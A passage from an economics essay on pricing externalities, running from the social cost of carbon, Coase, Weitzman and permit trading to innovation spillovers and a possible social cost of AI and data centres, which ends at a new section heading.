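The present value of $1,000 of damage 100 years from now is $138 at a discount rate of 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and $1.15 at 7 per cent. A government that used the 7 per cent rate would not spend $2 now to prevent $1,000 of harm to its citizens' great-grandchildren.

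It is reasonable to discount future costs because money invested today grows, and because people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. It is harder to justify caring less about people simply because they will live later, and Pigou thought that doing so showed a "defective" ability to see the future. The discount rate has a large effect on the estimate. The Environmental Protection Agency got its $190 in 2023 with a rate of 2 per cent, and the same calculation gave $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

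Academic estimates vary even more. In 2022 the economist Kevin Rennert and colleagues estimated $185, with a likely range from $44 to $413. Two years later Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig got more than $1,000, mainly because they used a different damage function, the step that O'Connor tried to estimate from laundry bills. They measured the losses from changes in global temperature, while earlier studies had used the local weather in each country.

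Official figures have also depended on whose losses count. According to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*, the social cost of carbon ranged from $42 to $190 a ton under the Obama and Biden administrations. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, discounted it at 3 and 7 per cent, and got less than $10. If every country counted only its own losses, most of the harm from each ton would go uncounted.

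The US government has now stopped making the estimate. In a White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told federal agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a law plainly requires it. Even where courts make them count the tons, the agencies "should not monetize the impacts". Clark argues that the estimates are too uncertain, and that setting them against firmer figures misleads the public. The uncertainties he lists include the discount rate, future growth and new technology, which are real difficulties, but also whether emissions are changing the climate at all, which is not seriously in doubt.

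Leaving a cost out of a calculation has the same effect as setting it at zero, and few estimates of the social cost of carbon are near zero. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles and said this would make Americans up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a series from the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates a loss of at least $700 billion for cars and other light vehicles. Part of the gap comes from climate damage, which the agency left out. The rest arises because the agency counted only the first two and a half years of the fuel savings that owners get from efficient cars.

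The agency has also begun to leave out deaths from air pollution, although these are the best-measured costs. In the same month, it repealed parts of a 2024 rule on toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the agency's analysis listed diseases linked to fine particles but "did not quantify or monetize" them. The omitted costs may have been small, because the maps of the expected change in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) use a scale of plus or minus a thousandth of a microgram. But the repeal also ended a requirement for these plants to measure their particle emissions continuously, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026), so later estimates will have less data to draw on. Resources for the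 Future expects the larger rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards, including some that are only proposals, to cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050.

### Applying the steps to AI

A social cost of AI, modeled on the social cost of carbon, would be the damage done by one more unit of AI use. One figure can cover all carbon dioxide because a ton does the same harm wherever it comes from. A page of AI-generated text might be a recipe or a forged medical study, so AI would need several figures. For each kind of harm, a different step between AI use and an estimate of the damage is missing.

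The pollution from the electricity that data centres use can be measured without serious gaps. Meters record the electricity, power companies know what their plants emit, and models like the one Muller and colleagues used can estimate the resulting damage, including the health costs. Electricity will therefore probably dominate the first attempts to add up what AI costs other people, just as cleaning bills dominated O'Connor's, whether or not it is the largest cost.

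The last step, putting the harm in dollars, is easy for job loss because lost earnings are already a dollar amount. The missing step, near the beginning, is establishing which job losses AI caused. A company that buys AI software and then cuts staff might have cut them anyway, and its payroll records do not show whether it would have. Economists would also have to decide how much of the loss is an external cost, since some of it is a pecuniary effect that benefits customers through lower prices.

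For damage to shared knowledge, the middle step is missing, because there is no standard unit for how much worse informed a town has become. It may be possible to estimate the cost without that step, as house prices allow for smoke. In the experiment with TikTok users, for example, students were asked what they would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone. Their answers leave out any harm they have not noticed, including their own false beliefs.

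Economists could at least roughly value the effects of an AI catastrophe, but they have no record of past cases from which to estimate its probability. No instrument can measure that probability the way one can measure a power plant's emissions. If the loss would be $100 trillion, the expected cost is $100 billion a year if the annual probability is 1 in 1,000, but $1 billion a year if it is 1 in 100,000.

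## What does a corrective tax do, and when does it fail?

Once economists have a figure for the harm that each unit of something does, a government can add that figure to the price. In the opening example, the demand curve is P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 20 to make. Suppose each unit also does 30 of damage to people outside the sale. Society then gains from another unit as long as its value to the buyer, 100 − Q, is more than 20 + 30, which holds up to the fiftieth unit. Untaxed firms go on selling until the eightieth. If they have to pay a tax of t on each unit, they stop where

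100 − Q = 20 + t,

and that is at the fiftieth unit when t is 30.

The tax removes 30 units that cost society 50 each and that buyers valued at 20 to 50. Buyers now pay 50 and buy less, so their surplus falls from 3,200 to 1,250. The government collects 30 on each of the 50 remaining units, and this 1,500 exactly offsets the damage those units do. Society's net gain is therefore 1,250, up from 800 without the tax. If the damage were 50 a unit, a tax of 50 would cut sales to 30 units and turn a net loss of 800 into a gain of 450.

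After the tax, the remaining units still cause 1,500 of smoke damage, and the people harmed get none of the revenue unless the government decides to pay them.

The rate doesn't have to be exactly right. In this example, the net gain at any tax up to 80 is

1,250 − (t − 30)² ÷ 2.

A tax of 15, half the correct rate, achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement. A tax of 60, twice the correct rate, achieves none, and anything higher is worse than no tax. So a government with a rough estimate of the harm can do a lot of good, provided the estimate is less than twice the actual harm.

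### Taxing the damage itself

A tax on each unit sold gives a firm no reason to make the product more cleanly. Suppose a unit costs 20 to make and does 30 of damage, and a filter that adds 10 to the cost cuts the damage to 10. With a tax of 30 on each unit, a firm that fits the filter has costs of 60 and loses its customers to rivals with costs of 50. If the government taxes the damage instead, the firm with the filter has costs of 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, and firms without filters lose their customers because their costs are still 50.

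| Policy | Price | Units sold | Total harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Tax of 30 on each unit | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Tax on the damage | 40 | 60 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Filter required, no tax | 30 | 70 | 700 | 1,750 |

Taxing pollution leaves people with more of the product and less pollution than taxing the product does. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, reaches this result by treating pollution as an input, like labour or fuel, that a factory uses less of when it costs more. In his model, a tax on output reduces pollution effectively only if every unit of output always brings the same amount of pollution. Coal smoke didn't meet this condition, because a careless furnace man could produce far more of it than a careful one while making the same amount of steel.

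Taxing damage requires measuring it. Power companies can meter the sulphur dioxide in their smokestacks continuously at a reasonable cost, but Fullerton points out that many other emissions are hard or impossible to measure. Regulators can much more easily check whether a firm has installed a piece of equipment, such as a catalytic converter. In the table, the rule requiring a filter does nearly as well as the tax on damage because the regulator ordered the right filter. Under such a rule, firms pay nothing for the remaining damage, so they produce slightly too much, and they have no reason to look for a better filter.

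### Coase's objection

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that preventing this kind of harm to one person always harms another. He thought economists had misunderstood the problem by asking only how to restrain the person causing the harm.

One of Coase's examples is a London court case from 1879. A confectioner had used machinery to pound ingredients in his kitchen for decades when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The noise made it hard for the doctor to listen to his patients' chests, so he sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop using the machinery. Coase pointed out that stopping the noise harmed the confectioner, just as the noise had harmed the doctor. There would have been no dispute if either had worked somewhere else.

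He also argued that the court's decision need not have settled whether the machinery ran. Suppose the machinery was worth £200 a year to the confectioner and the noise cost the doctor £100. If the law favoured the doctor, the confectioner could pay him £150 to put up with the noise, and both would be better off. If it favoured the confectioner, the doctor would offer at most £100 for quiet, and the confectioner would refuse. The machinery runs in both cases, and the law affects only who ends up richer. This result, now known as the Coase theorem, requires clear legal rights and bargaining that costs nothing. Coase called the second condition very unrealistic.

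Coase also used the two-sidedness of harm to argue against taxes. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, and the factory could prevent it with a device costing $90. If the tax is $100, the owner buys the device. But if the people nearby could avoid the smoke by moving away for $40, the tax has made society spend $90 on a problem it could have solved for $40. The tax also gives newcomers no reason to stay away from the factory, and each new arrival raises both the damage and the tax.

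A supporter of taxes could answer that the smoke's true cost in that case is only $40, which is what it costs people who respond sensibly. With a tax of $40, the factory would keep running and the neighbours would move. Coase accepted that a tax calculated in this way would work, but he could not imagine how a government would collect the information needed to set it. His objection is strong where the victims can avoid the harm cheaply. It is much weaker for soot over a large city, and weaker still for lead, which parents did not know their children were breathing.

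Simpson (1996), a legal historian who studied the affidavits in the confectioner's case, objected to the idea of two-sided harm itself. He argued that once a court stops asking who caused the harm, there is no end to the solutions it would have to compare. The doctor, for example, could have sold his house to a deaf person. Simpson also asked whether women should have to stay indoors at night if that were the cheapest way to prevent assaults. Most people would say no because they think the person doing the harm should be the one to change, a judgement that Coase's calculation leaves out.

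Simpson's account also gives reason to be cautious about bargaining, since the doctor and the confectioner went to court even though they were neighbours with only one dispute.

Bargaining is far harder when the victims are a whole town. In the example with damage of 30 a unit, cutting output from 80 to 50 would save the residents 900 and cost the buyers 450, so in principle the residents could pay 500 for the cut and come out ahead. But if there are 10,000 residents, each gains only 9 cents from the cut, less than the price of posting a letter, and each does best by letting the others pay. Giving the residents a legal right to clean air would not help much, because the firms would then need 10,000 signatures, and any one resident could hold out for a better price. Leaded petrol had tens of millions of people on both sides. Coase wrote that smoke could affect "a vast number of people", and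 that in such cases government regulation might well be an improvement. He insisted only that regulation has its own costs, and that doing nothing sometimes costs less.

### A tax or a cap

Instead of taxing harm, a government can cap the amount and let the market set the price. In the example, a cap of 50 units has the same effect on output as a tax of 30. Economists had still often favoured prices, and Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), set out to find when prices were the better choice.

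A common argument for taxes is that they require less information than rules. The law professors Masur and Posner write in *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015) that a regulator setting a tax needs to know only the harm, while a regulator writing a rule also needs to know the benefits of the activity. This is true when every unit does the same damage. If demand in the example rose to 120 − Q, the tax of 30 would still be correct, while the cap of 50 would be 20 units too low. But an extra ton of soot may do more harm in dirty air than in clean air. The right tax then depends on how much firms will still emit, which depends on their costs. Weitzman held that in general a regulator needs exactly the same information to choose the right price as to choose the right quantity.

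The choice between a tax and a quantity limit matters when the regulator is unsure of the costs. Suppose each further ton of pollution costs firms more to clean up than the last, so marginal cost has a positive slope, C″. Each further ton cleaned up also does less good than the last, so marginal benefit has a negative slope, B″. The regulator chooses a target where it expects marginal cost and marginal benefit to be equal, at p dollars a ton. It can order firms to meet the target, or it can charge them p dollars for every ton they still emit.

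The marginal cost then turns out to be higher than expected by an amount a, which is negative if the cost is lower. Firms know this and the regulator does not. Under the order, they clean up the target amount anyway. Under the charge, they clean up until the last ton costs them p. If x is the amount by which they go beyond the target, then

p + a + C″x = p, so x = −a ÷ C″.

Compared with the order, the benefit changes by px + B″x² ÷ 2, and the cost changes by (p + a)x + C″x² ÷ 2. Subtracting the second from the first and substituting for x gives

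a²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²).

The regulator can't know a in advance, but it may know roughly how large such surprises tend to be. The average of a² is the variance of the marginal cost, σ², so the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²).

Because the slope of marginal benefit, B″, is negative, setting a price is better than setting a quantity when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when marginal cost is flatter.

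For example, suppose each further ton costs $2 more to clean up than the last, and the cost per ton is equally likely to turn out $20 higher or lower than expected, a variance of 400. Under the charge, firms then clean up 10 tons fewer or 10 tons more than the target. If the benefit of each further ton falls by only 50 cents, the charge is better than a fixed limit by an average of 400 × 1.5 ÷ 8 = $75. If the benefit falls by $6, the charge is worse by $200. In the first case the last ten tons are worth about as much as any others, so it makes sense to skip them when they are expensive, whereas in the second, skipping them allows serious harm.

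This is why a cap is safer when harm rises steeply past a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. A government could offer airlines a price per flight, but getting too few planes would be disastrous. For carbon dioxide, the formula favours a tax, at least over a short period. One year's emissions add only a little to what has built up over more than a century, so the harm from each ton depends very little on that year's total. That could change if the climate were close to a threshold.

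The formula also shows that wrongly choosing a price can be much worse than wrongly choosing a cap. If marginal benefit is very steep, or marginal cost nearly flat, the loss from choosing a price can grow without limit. The gain from choosing a price is large only when both are nearly flat and marginal cost is the steeper of the two. Weitzman therefore thought that cautious planners who were unsure of the slopes would often prefer a cap. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the comparison, since neither a price nor a cap adjusts to it. The exception is when harm tends to be greatest when cleaning up is most expensive, which favours the cap.

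A tax has an advantage over fixed limits when there are many separate polluters, because those who can clean up cheaply then make most of the cuts. A cap can do the same if firms may trade their shares of it. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the things being regulated are not perfect substitutes, such as emissions that fall on different places.

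### When each unit does a different amount of harm

In *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* (2015), the law professor Victor Fleischer argues that corrective taxes work well in far fewer cases than their supporters think. Most proposals would tax every unit at the same rate, which assumes that every unit does the same harm.

Suppose half of the demand in the example comes from careful users who do no damage, and the other half from careless users who do 60 of damage per unit. The average damage is still 30 per unit, and a tax of 30 still raises the net gain from 800 to 1,250. But the careful users now buy 25 units instead of 40, although their use harms nobody. The careless users also buy 25, although each unit beyond 10 does more harm than good. If the government could tax the careless users 60 per unit and the careful users nothing, the net gain would be 1,700, so the single rate achieves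 half of the possible improvement.

VoxEU's *Designing alcohol taxes* points out that a heavy drinker's tenth beer of the evening is likely to do other people more harm than a light drinker's first, yet a beer tax charges both drinkers the same. A petrol tax has a similar problem, because old cars emit much more pollution per gallon than new ones and the tax cannot distinguish between them. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best possible petrol tax removes less than a third of the welfare loss from vehicle pollution. Fullerton and West, who matched 1,261 American cars and their owners to emissions tests from California, reached a more favourable estimate. They found that a petrol tax alone achieves 62 per cent of the gain from an ideal emissions tax, and that adding taxes on engine size and the age of the car raises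 this to 71 per cent. How well a single rate works depends on how uneven the harm is and who cuts back in response to the tax, and estimates of both vary.

Fleischer accepts corrective taxes in two cases. The first is pollution that does the same harm wherever it comes from, such as carbon dioxide. The second is harm that varies in a way officials can easily see and sort into categories, as traffic congestion varies with the time of day. AI-generated text, whose harm varies from page to page, fits neither case.

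### Where pollution pricing came from

*A History of Pricing Pollution* (Banzhaf 2020) shows that the usual textbook history of pollution taxes, in which economists rediscovered Pigou's idea in the 1960s and applied it to the environment, is mostly wrong. The leading writer on the subject in the 1960s was Allen Kneese, who proposed in 1964 that factories and cities should pay for the waste they put into rivers. Banzhaf found 982 works from 1962 to 1972 that mention Kneese without Pigou and 65 that mention both. The phrase "Pigouvian tax" and its close variants appeared 12 times in the 1960s in JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals. The label caught on after 1971, when William Baumol and Wallace Oates described Kneese's work as part of a Pigouvian tradition.

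An idea can have influence without being cited. Kneese wrote in 1964 that economists had long held that taxes could counteract harms of this kind, so the idea was already familiar. But Banzhaf finds stronger links to American research on irrigation, dams and shared resources such as fisheries. Kneese mainly reasoned by imagining a single company that owned everything along a river, from the factories upstream to the beaches downstream. Such a company would weigh the factories' savings from polluting against the beaches' lost visitors. He took this approach from Coase's work on why firms exist.

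Kneese did not think anyone could yet measure the damage from an extra ton of waste, so he suggested starting from a target for water quality. The regulator would set a charge and adjust it until the river met the target. Baumol and Oates later proved that such a charge meets the target at the lowest total cost. Every polluter cuts back until removing another ton would cost more than the charge, so no polluter makes expensive cuts while another skips cheap ones. Charges are therefore useful even for harms that nobody can price, as long as people can agree on a target and measure the emissions.

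The idea of trading pollution rights came from two other economists. In 1968 John Dales proposed that a government issue a fixed number of rights, each good for one ton, and let people buy and sell them. Thomas Crocker had suggested a more complicated system in 1966, in which a polluter would need more rights for a ton that drifted over a city than for a ton that mostly missed it. Crocker's system answers Fleischer's objection, but it needs a separate market for each place the pollution reaches. Both men thought conservationists might buy rights and leave them unused, though they came to expect little of this. Each conservationist would benefit from the others' purchases without paying, the same problem that prevents a town from bargaining with its factories.

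### Why governments mostly chose rules

American regulators have largely ignored corrective taxes. Masur and Posner found no case in which the Environmental Protection Agency, or any other federal agency, had ordered one. They found only twenty references to Pigou or his taxes in the whole Congressional Record. Only one of these concerned pending legislation, a bill that became the Noise Control Act of 1972, and that law gave the agency the power to regulate aircraft noise with rules rather than taxes.

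Masur and Posner think agencies rarely use corrective taxes mainly because they do not believe they have the legal authority to tax, and argue that existing laws often do give it to them. They also discuss other obstacles. The harm is hard to value, but regulators also have to value it when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. Rules have organised supporters, such as the makers of the required equipment and established firms that want to keep newcomers out. People on the right dislike taxes, and people on the left dislike letting companies pay to go on doing harm. Officials have little to gain from trying something new.

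The example suggests that who pays is another reason. A tax on the damage is slightly better for society than a rule requiring the filter, with a net benefit of 1,800 against 1,750. But under the tax the product costs 40 instead of 30, and buyers' surplus is 1,800 instead of 2,450. The residents suffer 600 of harm instead of 700. Buyers therefore lose 650 under the tax while residents gain 100, and the government keeps 600 in revenue. Fullerton adds that simple models like this one leave out the transition, when firms sell equipment at a loss and workers have to retrain or move.

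Weitzman was struck that companies, too, rarely let their divisions trade with one another at set prices instead of giving them orders. Ford and General Motors had tried such trading on a limited scale and gone back to ordinary planning.

Permits avoid the political problem if the government gives them away. In the example, if no filter is available, a cap of 50 units raises the price to 50, as a tax of 30 would, but the firms keep the 1,500 that the tax would have raised. Buyers pay more and the public loses the revenue, but the industry may support the policy instead of opposing it.

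### Trading in lead and sulphur

The United States was already allowing some trades in pollution in the 1970s. According to Banzhaf, the Environmental Protection Agency let new factories open in areas with dirty air if they could get an existing polluter to cut 1.2 tons for each ton they added. These trades were local, and the agency had to approve each one. Trading in lead followed in the 1980s, when the agency tightened its limits on lead in petrol. Large refineries could cheaply make high-octane petrol without lead, but many small ones could not. The agency let refineries sell the difference if they used less lead than the limit allowed, and later let them save it for future use. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers 2003) estimates that the system saved hundreds of millions of dollars, and that letting refineries save unused lead rights made the reduction happen sooner.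 *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Newell and Kerr 2003) follows individual refineries from 1971 to 1995 and finds evidence that trading encouraged them to invest in new technology where it made economic sense.

According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the scheme, trading mattered more for its political effect than for the money it saved. The administration had promised businesses relief from regulation, and small refineries could not afford new equipment. Trading let them comply by buying rights from larger competitors, which made it possible to agree on a strict limit.

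The scheme for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, was much larger. In 1990, Congress set out to cut emissions by 10 million tons, or half, from their 1980 level (Stavins, 2005, *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading*). The first phase covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, at 110 power plants. The industry received a fixed number of allowances, and each company had to hold one for every ton it emitted (Burtraw, *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits*).

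Suppose one plant can remove a ton of pollution for $100 and another for $400. If each has to remove one ton, the total cost is $500. If the first plant instead removes two tons for $200 and sells its spare allowance to the second for $250, each plant is $150 better off and the air is just as clean.

Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*, judged the programme a great success by almost all measures. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, agree that it performed well, but attribute a substantial part of the savings to the earlier deregulation of the railways, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states. They also think the government "did the right thing for the wrong reason", because Congress was worried about acid rain but most of the benefit came from the health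 effects of cleaner air.

Companies could trade a ton of pollution for a ton anywhere in the country, as Dales had proposed, even though a ton upwind of a large city kills more people than a ton upwind of empty land. Crocker's version would have needed roughly the prices that Muller and colleagues later calculated for each pollutant at each of 10,000 sources. The simpler one-for-one design made trading easy, but it gave companies no reason to make their cuts where the most people would benefit.

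Schmalensee and Stavins report that court decisions, and the regulations that followed them, caused the market to collapse. By then conservative politicians were attacking cap-and-trade, although Republican administrations had been the first to adopt it.

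## Do a technology's unpaid benefits offset its unpaid costs?

A corrective tax charges firms for the harm they do to outsiders. But firms also benefit outsiders without being paid, as when engineers study a rival's invention and use the idea in their own machine. Economists call this a positive externality, or spillover. Faivre and Cen note that Pigou's examples included such benefits as well as factory smoke. General-purpose technologies produce large spillovers. If the spillovers from AI are worth more than the harm it does, companies already produce too little AI, and a tax could leave society worse off.

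Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), two business-school economists, argue in the Brookings Institution paper *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that markets usually reward innovation too little, and that regulating AI too strongly would worsen the problem and discourage experiments.

### How little inventors keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the people who create new technology had received about 2.2 per cent of the gains from it in American business outside farming since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

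He worked this out from profits. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can hold its price and keep the saving, or competition can force the price down and hand the saving to customers. If innovators kept most of what they created, profit margins would widen a lot whenever productivity grew quickly. Nordhaus found that innovators kept only about 7 per cent of a new saving at first, and that this advantage then faded by about 20 per cent a year. The saving itself lasts much longer. If it lasts for ever and the discount rate is 9 per cent, the innovator's share of the whole gain is

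7 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2 per cent.

The figure is an average, and a drug company with a strong patent keeps far more. Productivity also rises for reasons other than innovation, such as factories running closer to capacity. But *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction. Even if the true share were several times higher, most of the gain would still go to other people.

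Investors have sometimes assumed that companies will keep most of the gains from new technology. Nordhaus calculated that if the companies of the late-1990s "new economy" could have kept 90 per cent of the gains from faster productivity growth, their value would have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described a spillover that is particularly strong in general-purpose technologies, with the semiconductor as their main case. A better chip makes it worthwhile to invent new products that use chips, and each new product gives chip makers a bigger market and a reason to improve the chip again. But chip makers can't collect the full value of those products, and the companies that invent the products can't charge other industries for the better chips that their orders helped to pay for. So both sides invest too little, and improvements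 come later than they could.

### Too little invention or too little use

Much of the 98 per cent that innovators don't keep goes to buyers through lower prices. The worked example already counts this benefit: buyers received the entire private surplus, and the best tax still equalled the harm. A low price doesn't lead buyers to use too little of a product. The innovator's small share instead affects the earlier decision whether to invent the product.

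Suppose the numbers in the example are totals over the product's life, each unit does 30 of harm, and inventing the product costs 50. The inventor keeps 2.2 per cent of what buyers gain. Without a tax, the inventor's share is 70, so the inventor goes ahead. With a tax of 30 per unit, buyers gain 1,250 and the inventor's share is 27.5, so nobody invents the product.

The government does better to keep the tax at 30 and put 25 towards the research than to cut the tax to 12. The cut would leave the inventor with 51, just enough to go ahead, but firms would then sell too many units.

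| Policy | Invented? | Net gain after research costs |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | Yes | 750 |
| Tax of 30 | No | 0 |
| Tax of 12 | Yes | 1,038 |
| Tax of 30 and a research grant of 25 | Yes | 1,200 |

The market fails in two ways, because firms ignore the harm they cause and inventors ignore most of the benefit they create for others. A single tax rate has to compromise between these problems, while a tax on the harm and a grant for invention can address them separately. The grant works this well only if officials can recognise an invention worth funding and raising the money costs nothing, so the real advantage of using both would be smaller.

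A large total benefit does little to justify a harm that firms could avoid cheaply. Cars were very useful in the 1920s, but they could have run on petrol containing alcohol instead of lead. Regulators therefore had to weigh the harm to children's IQ only against the cost of making petrol another way, not against the value of driving.

### Changing which inventions get made

Support for research can also change the direction of invention. Scientists build on earlier work, so a technology that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, even if a rival would have been safer. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But American submarines used light-water reactors, and private companies then built on that work for power stations.

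Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy. Scientists work on whichever promises more profit. The more advanced technology gives them a better starting point and usually a bigger market, while the backward one has the advantage of a higher price. When one input can easily replace the other, the advanced technology wins. Leaving out a small correction, clean research earns

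(C ÷ D)ᵏ

times as much as dirty research. C and D are the quality of the clean and dirty technologies, and k is larger when one input replaces the other more easily. For one of the cases in the paper, k is 4/3. If clean technology is half as good as dirty technology, clean research then earns only 40 per cent as much. Scientists choose dirty research, the gap widens, and pollution grows until it causes a disaster.

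A subsidy that adds about 150 per cent to the profits from clean research would reverse this. Once clean technology is three-quarters as good as dirty technology, a subsidy of about 47 per cent is enough, and once it has caught up, the government can end the subsidy. That may still take a long time. If clean technology improves by 2 per cent a year, as the paper assumes, it would take 35 years to double in quality.

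The answer depends mainly on how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Given the paper's other numbers, a temporary subsidy can prevent disaster only if the elasticity is at least 1.5. At 1.2, the government has to intervene permanently, because a richer economy uses more of both inputs and dirty production keeps growing by about 0.4 per cent a year even after every scientist has switched to clean technology. Below 1, the economy can't grow unless both inputs do, so only an end to growth prevents disaster.

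The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax, which cuts current pollution, with a research subsidy, which changes future technology. It also subsidizes machines, because patent holders charge too much for them. Even alone, a carbon tax pushes scientists towards clean research. Studies that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that energy prices affected the number of energy-saving patents, and that air conditioners became more efficient after oil prices rose. But in one of their examples, a carbon tax without the research subsidy has to start 40 times higher.

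Delaying the switch to clean technology makes it harder because dirty technology keeps improving. The estimated cost of a ten-year delay ranges from 0.04 to 8.5 per cent of consumption, depending on the discount rate and how easily clean and dirty inputs can replace each other, so the model is much more useful for choosing which policies to combine than for estimating how large the losses would be.

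The results also change if research can make existing machines less polluting but can't produce a clean replacement. The subsidy then has to be permanent, and it slows growth. This may be closer to AI's situation, where a lot of safety research aims to improve the same models that cause the harm.

Officials also have to know which direction to encourage. EIG's *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, points out that inventors often end up with something they didn't expect. The microwave oven began when an engineer noticed that a chocolate bar had melted while he was working beside a magnetron, a device that generates microwaves.

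### When nobody knows which path is harmful

In the clean and dirty model, everyone knows which technology is dirty. Gans drops this assumption, with AI in mind. He imagines two versions of a general-purpose technology, A and B. Some industries are better suited to A and others to B. Each version is either harmless or harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is at most 50%. Research improves a version one step at a time. The harm outweighs the gain from one step but not from two, so a harmful version is worth using only after two steps.

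People find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it, and wider use makes any harm more likely to show up. Suppose a version has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. If half of all industries use it for a period and nothing goes wrong, that chance falls to 25 per cent. If all of them use it without harm, the chance falls to zero.

Suppose a step is worth 100 and the harm is 125, for an industry perfectly suited to the technology. A has advanced one step, every industry has used it, and it has turned out to be harmful. B is untried. Gans shows that scientists should sometimes put more of their research into A, the version known to be harmful, which he calls doubling down. A second step in A would make it worth 200 − 125 = 75. If B has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, its expected harm is 50, so a first step in B would make it worth 100 − 50 = 50. More of the research should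 go to A unless the chance that B is harmful is below 20 per cent.

Suppose both research efforts succeed, so that A gives 200 and B gives 100 before counting harm. Each industry pays tax in proportion to its benefit from the technology. The table shows how many industries choose A under each policy. The net gain is the average across all industries after subtracting expected harm.

| Policy | Industries using A | Net gain |
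|---|---|---|
| No tax | 67% | 47.2 |
| Tax of 125 on A and 50 on B | 60% | 47.5 |
| Tax of 125 on A only | 43% | 45.7 |
| Tax of 50 on A only | 60% | 47.5 |
| Firms pay for harm after it happens | 56% | 47.4 |
| Ban on using A | 0% | 25.0 |

A government can therefore reach the best outcome by taxing each version at its expected harm, even before it knows whether B is harmful. Gans proves that such a tax also leads scientists to pursue the right research path, setting aside the separate problem that they crowd into whichever path is ahead. But he doubts that governments could tax a technology that has not yet hurt anyone. If they tax only A, too many industries move to B, whose risk is untaxed. In this example, a full tax on A alone is worse than no tax.

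The tax of 50 on A corrects for this, but officials can calculate it only after they see how far research has advanced each version. If the chance that B is harmful were 50 per cent, the best tax on A would be zero.

Liability, which makes firms pay after harm occurs, avoids this problem because firms consider B's risk for themselves. It falls slightly short because B would cause harm of 125, and firms that gain only 100 from B cannot pay more than 100. Gans finds that liability always does at least as well as a tax on known harm, and that such a tax does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research is worst because people keep using the harmful version but nobody improves it.

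His ranking depends on the size of the harm. If it is worth more than two steps of progress, a version known to be harmful is never worth using, and the case for a ban is much stronger. The model is also optimistic about learning. If every industry uses a technology for one period without visible harm, everyone can be sure it is safe. But leaded petrol was on sale for decades before its harm to the public was clear. (In separate work, Gans asks how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the harm.)

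Researchers may be able to find some harms in the laboratory, and Gans accepts that this would justify more caution before adoption. But Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, point out that firms that look for harms early spend resources they could have used to innovate. They find that in some cases it is best for regulators to do all the investigating.

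### When the only tax falls on every use

The case for two instruments depends on being able to charge for the harm itself. Governments can charge for the pollution from a data centre's electricity, and a company that switches to clean power then pays less without doing less computing. But *AI Cap-and-Trade* also describes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces, and this tax is the same whatever the text is for.

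If a government can't separate the harm from the benefit, the best tax on each use is

marginal external cost − marginal external benefit.

If each unit causes harm of 30 and a spillover benefit of 20, the best tax is 10 per unit. If the spillover is also 30, the best tax is zero, and a tax of 30 would cut sales from 80 units to 50 and cost society 450. If the spillover is 40, the government should pay people 10 for each unit they use. In such cases the objection that unpaid benefits offset unpaid costs is correct, and taxing the harm alone leaves society worse off than no tax.

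Only benefits to outsiders count in this formula. The time a chatbot saves its user doesn't count, because the user already considers it when deciding whether to pay. Spillovers from research don't count either if the government can support research directly. The benefit that counts is the good one more use does for other people, for example by helping to pay for a better model or showing a competitor what is possible. Opponents of a tax on all AI use would need an estimate of this benefit, which is at least as hard to measure as the harm because nobody records what one company learns by watching another.

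## What do AI data centres cost the people around them?

A data centre is a building full of computers that needs electricity to run them and often water to cool them. Data centres used about 4.7 per cent of American electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5 to 15.3 per cent by 2030, largely because of AI, according to Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*. Other people can be harmed by pollution from generating the power, higher electricity bills and local water shortages.

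### Pollution from power plants

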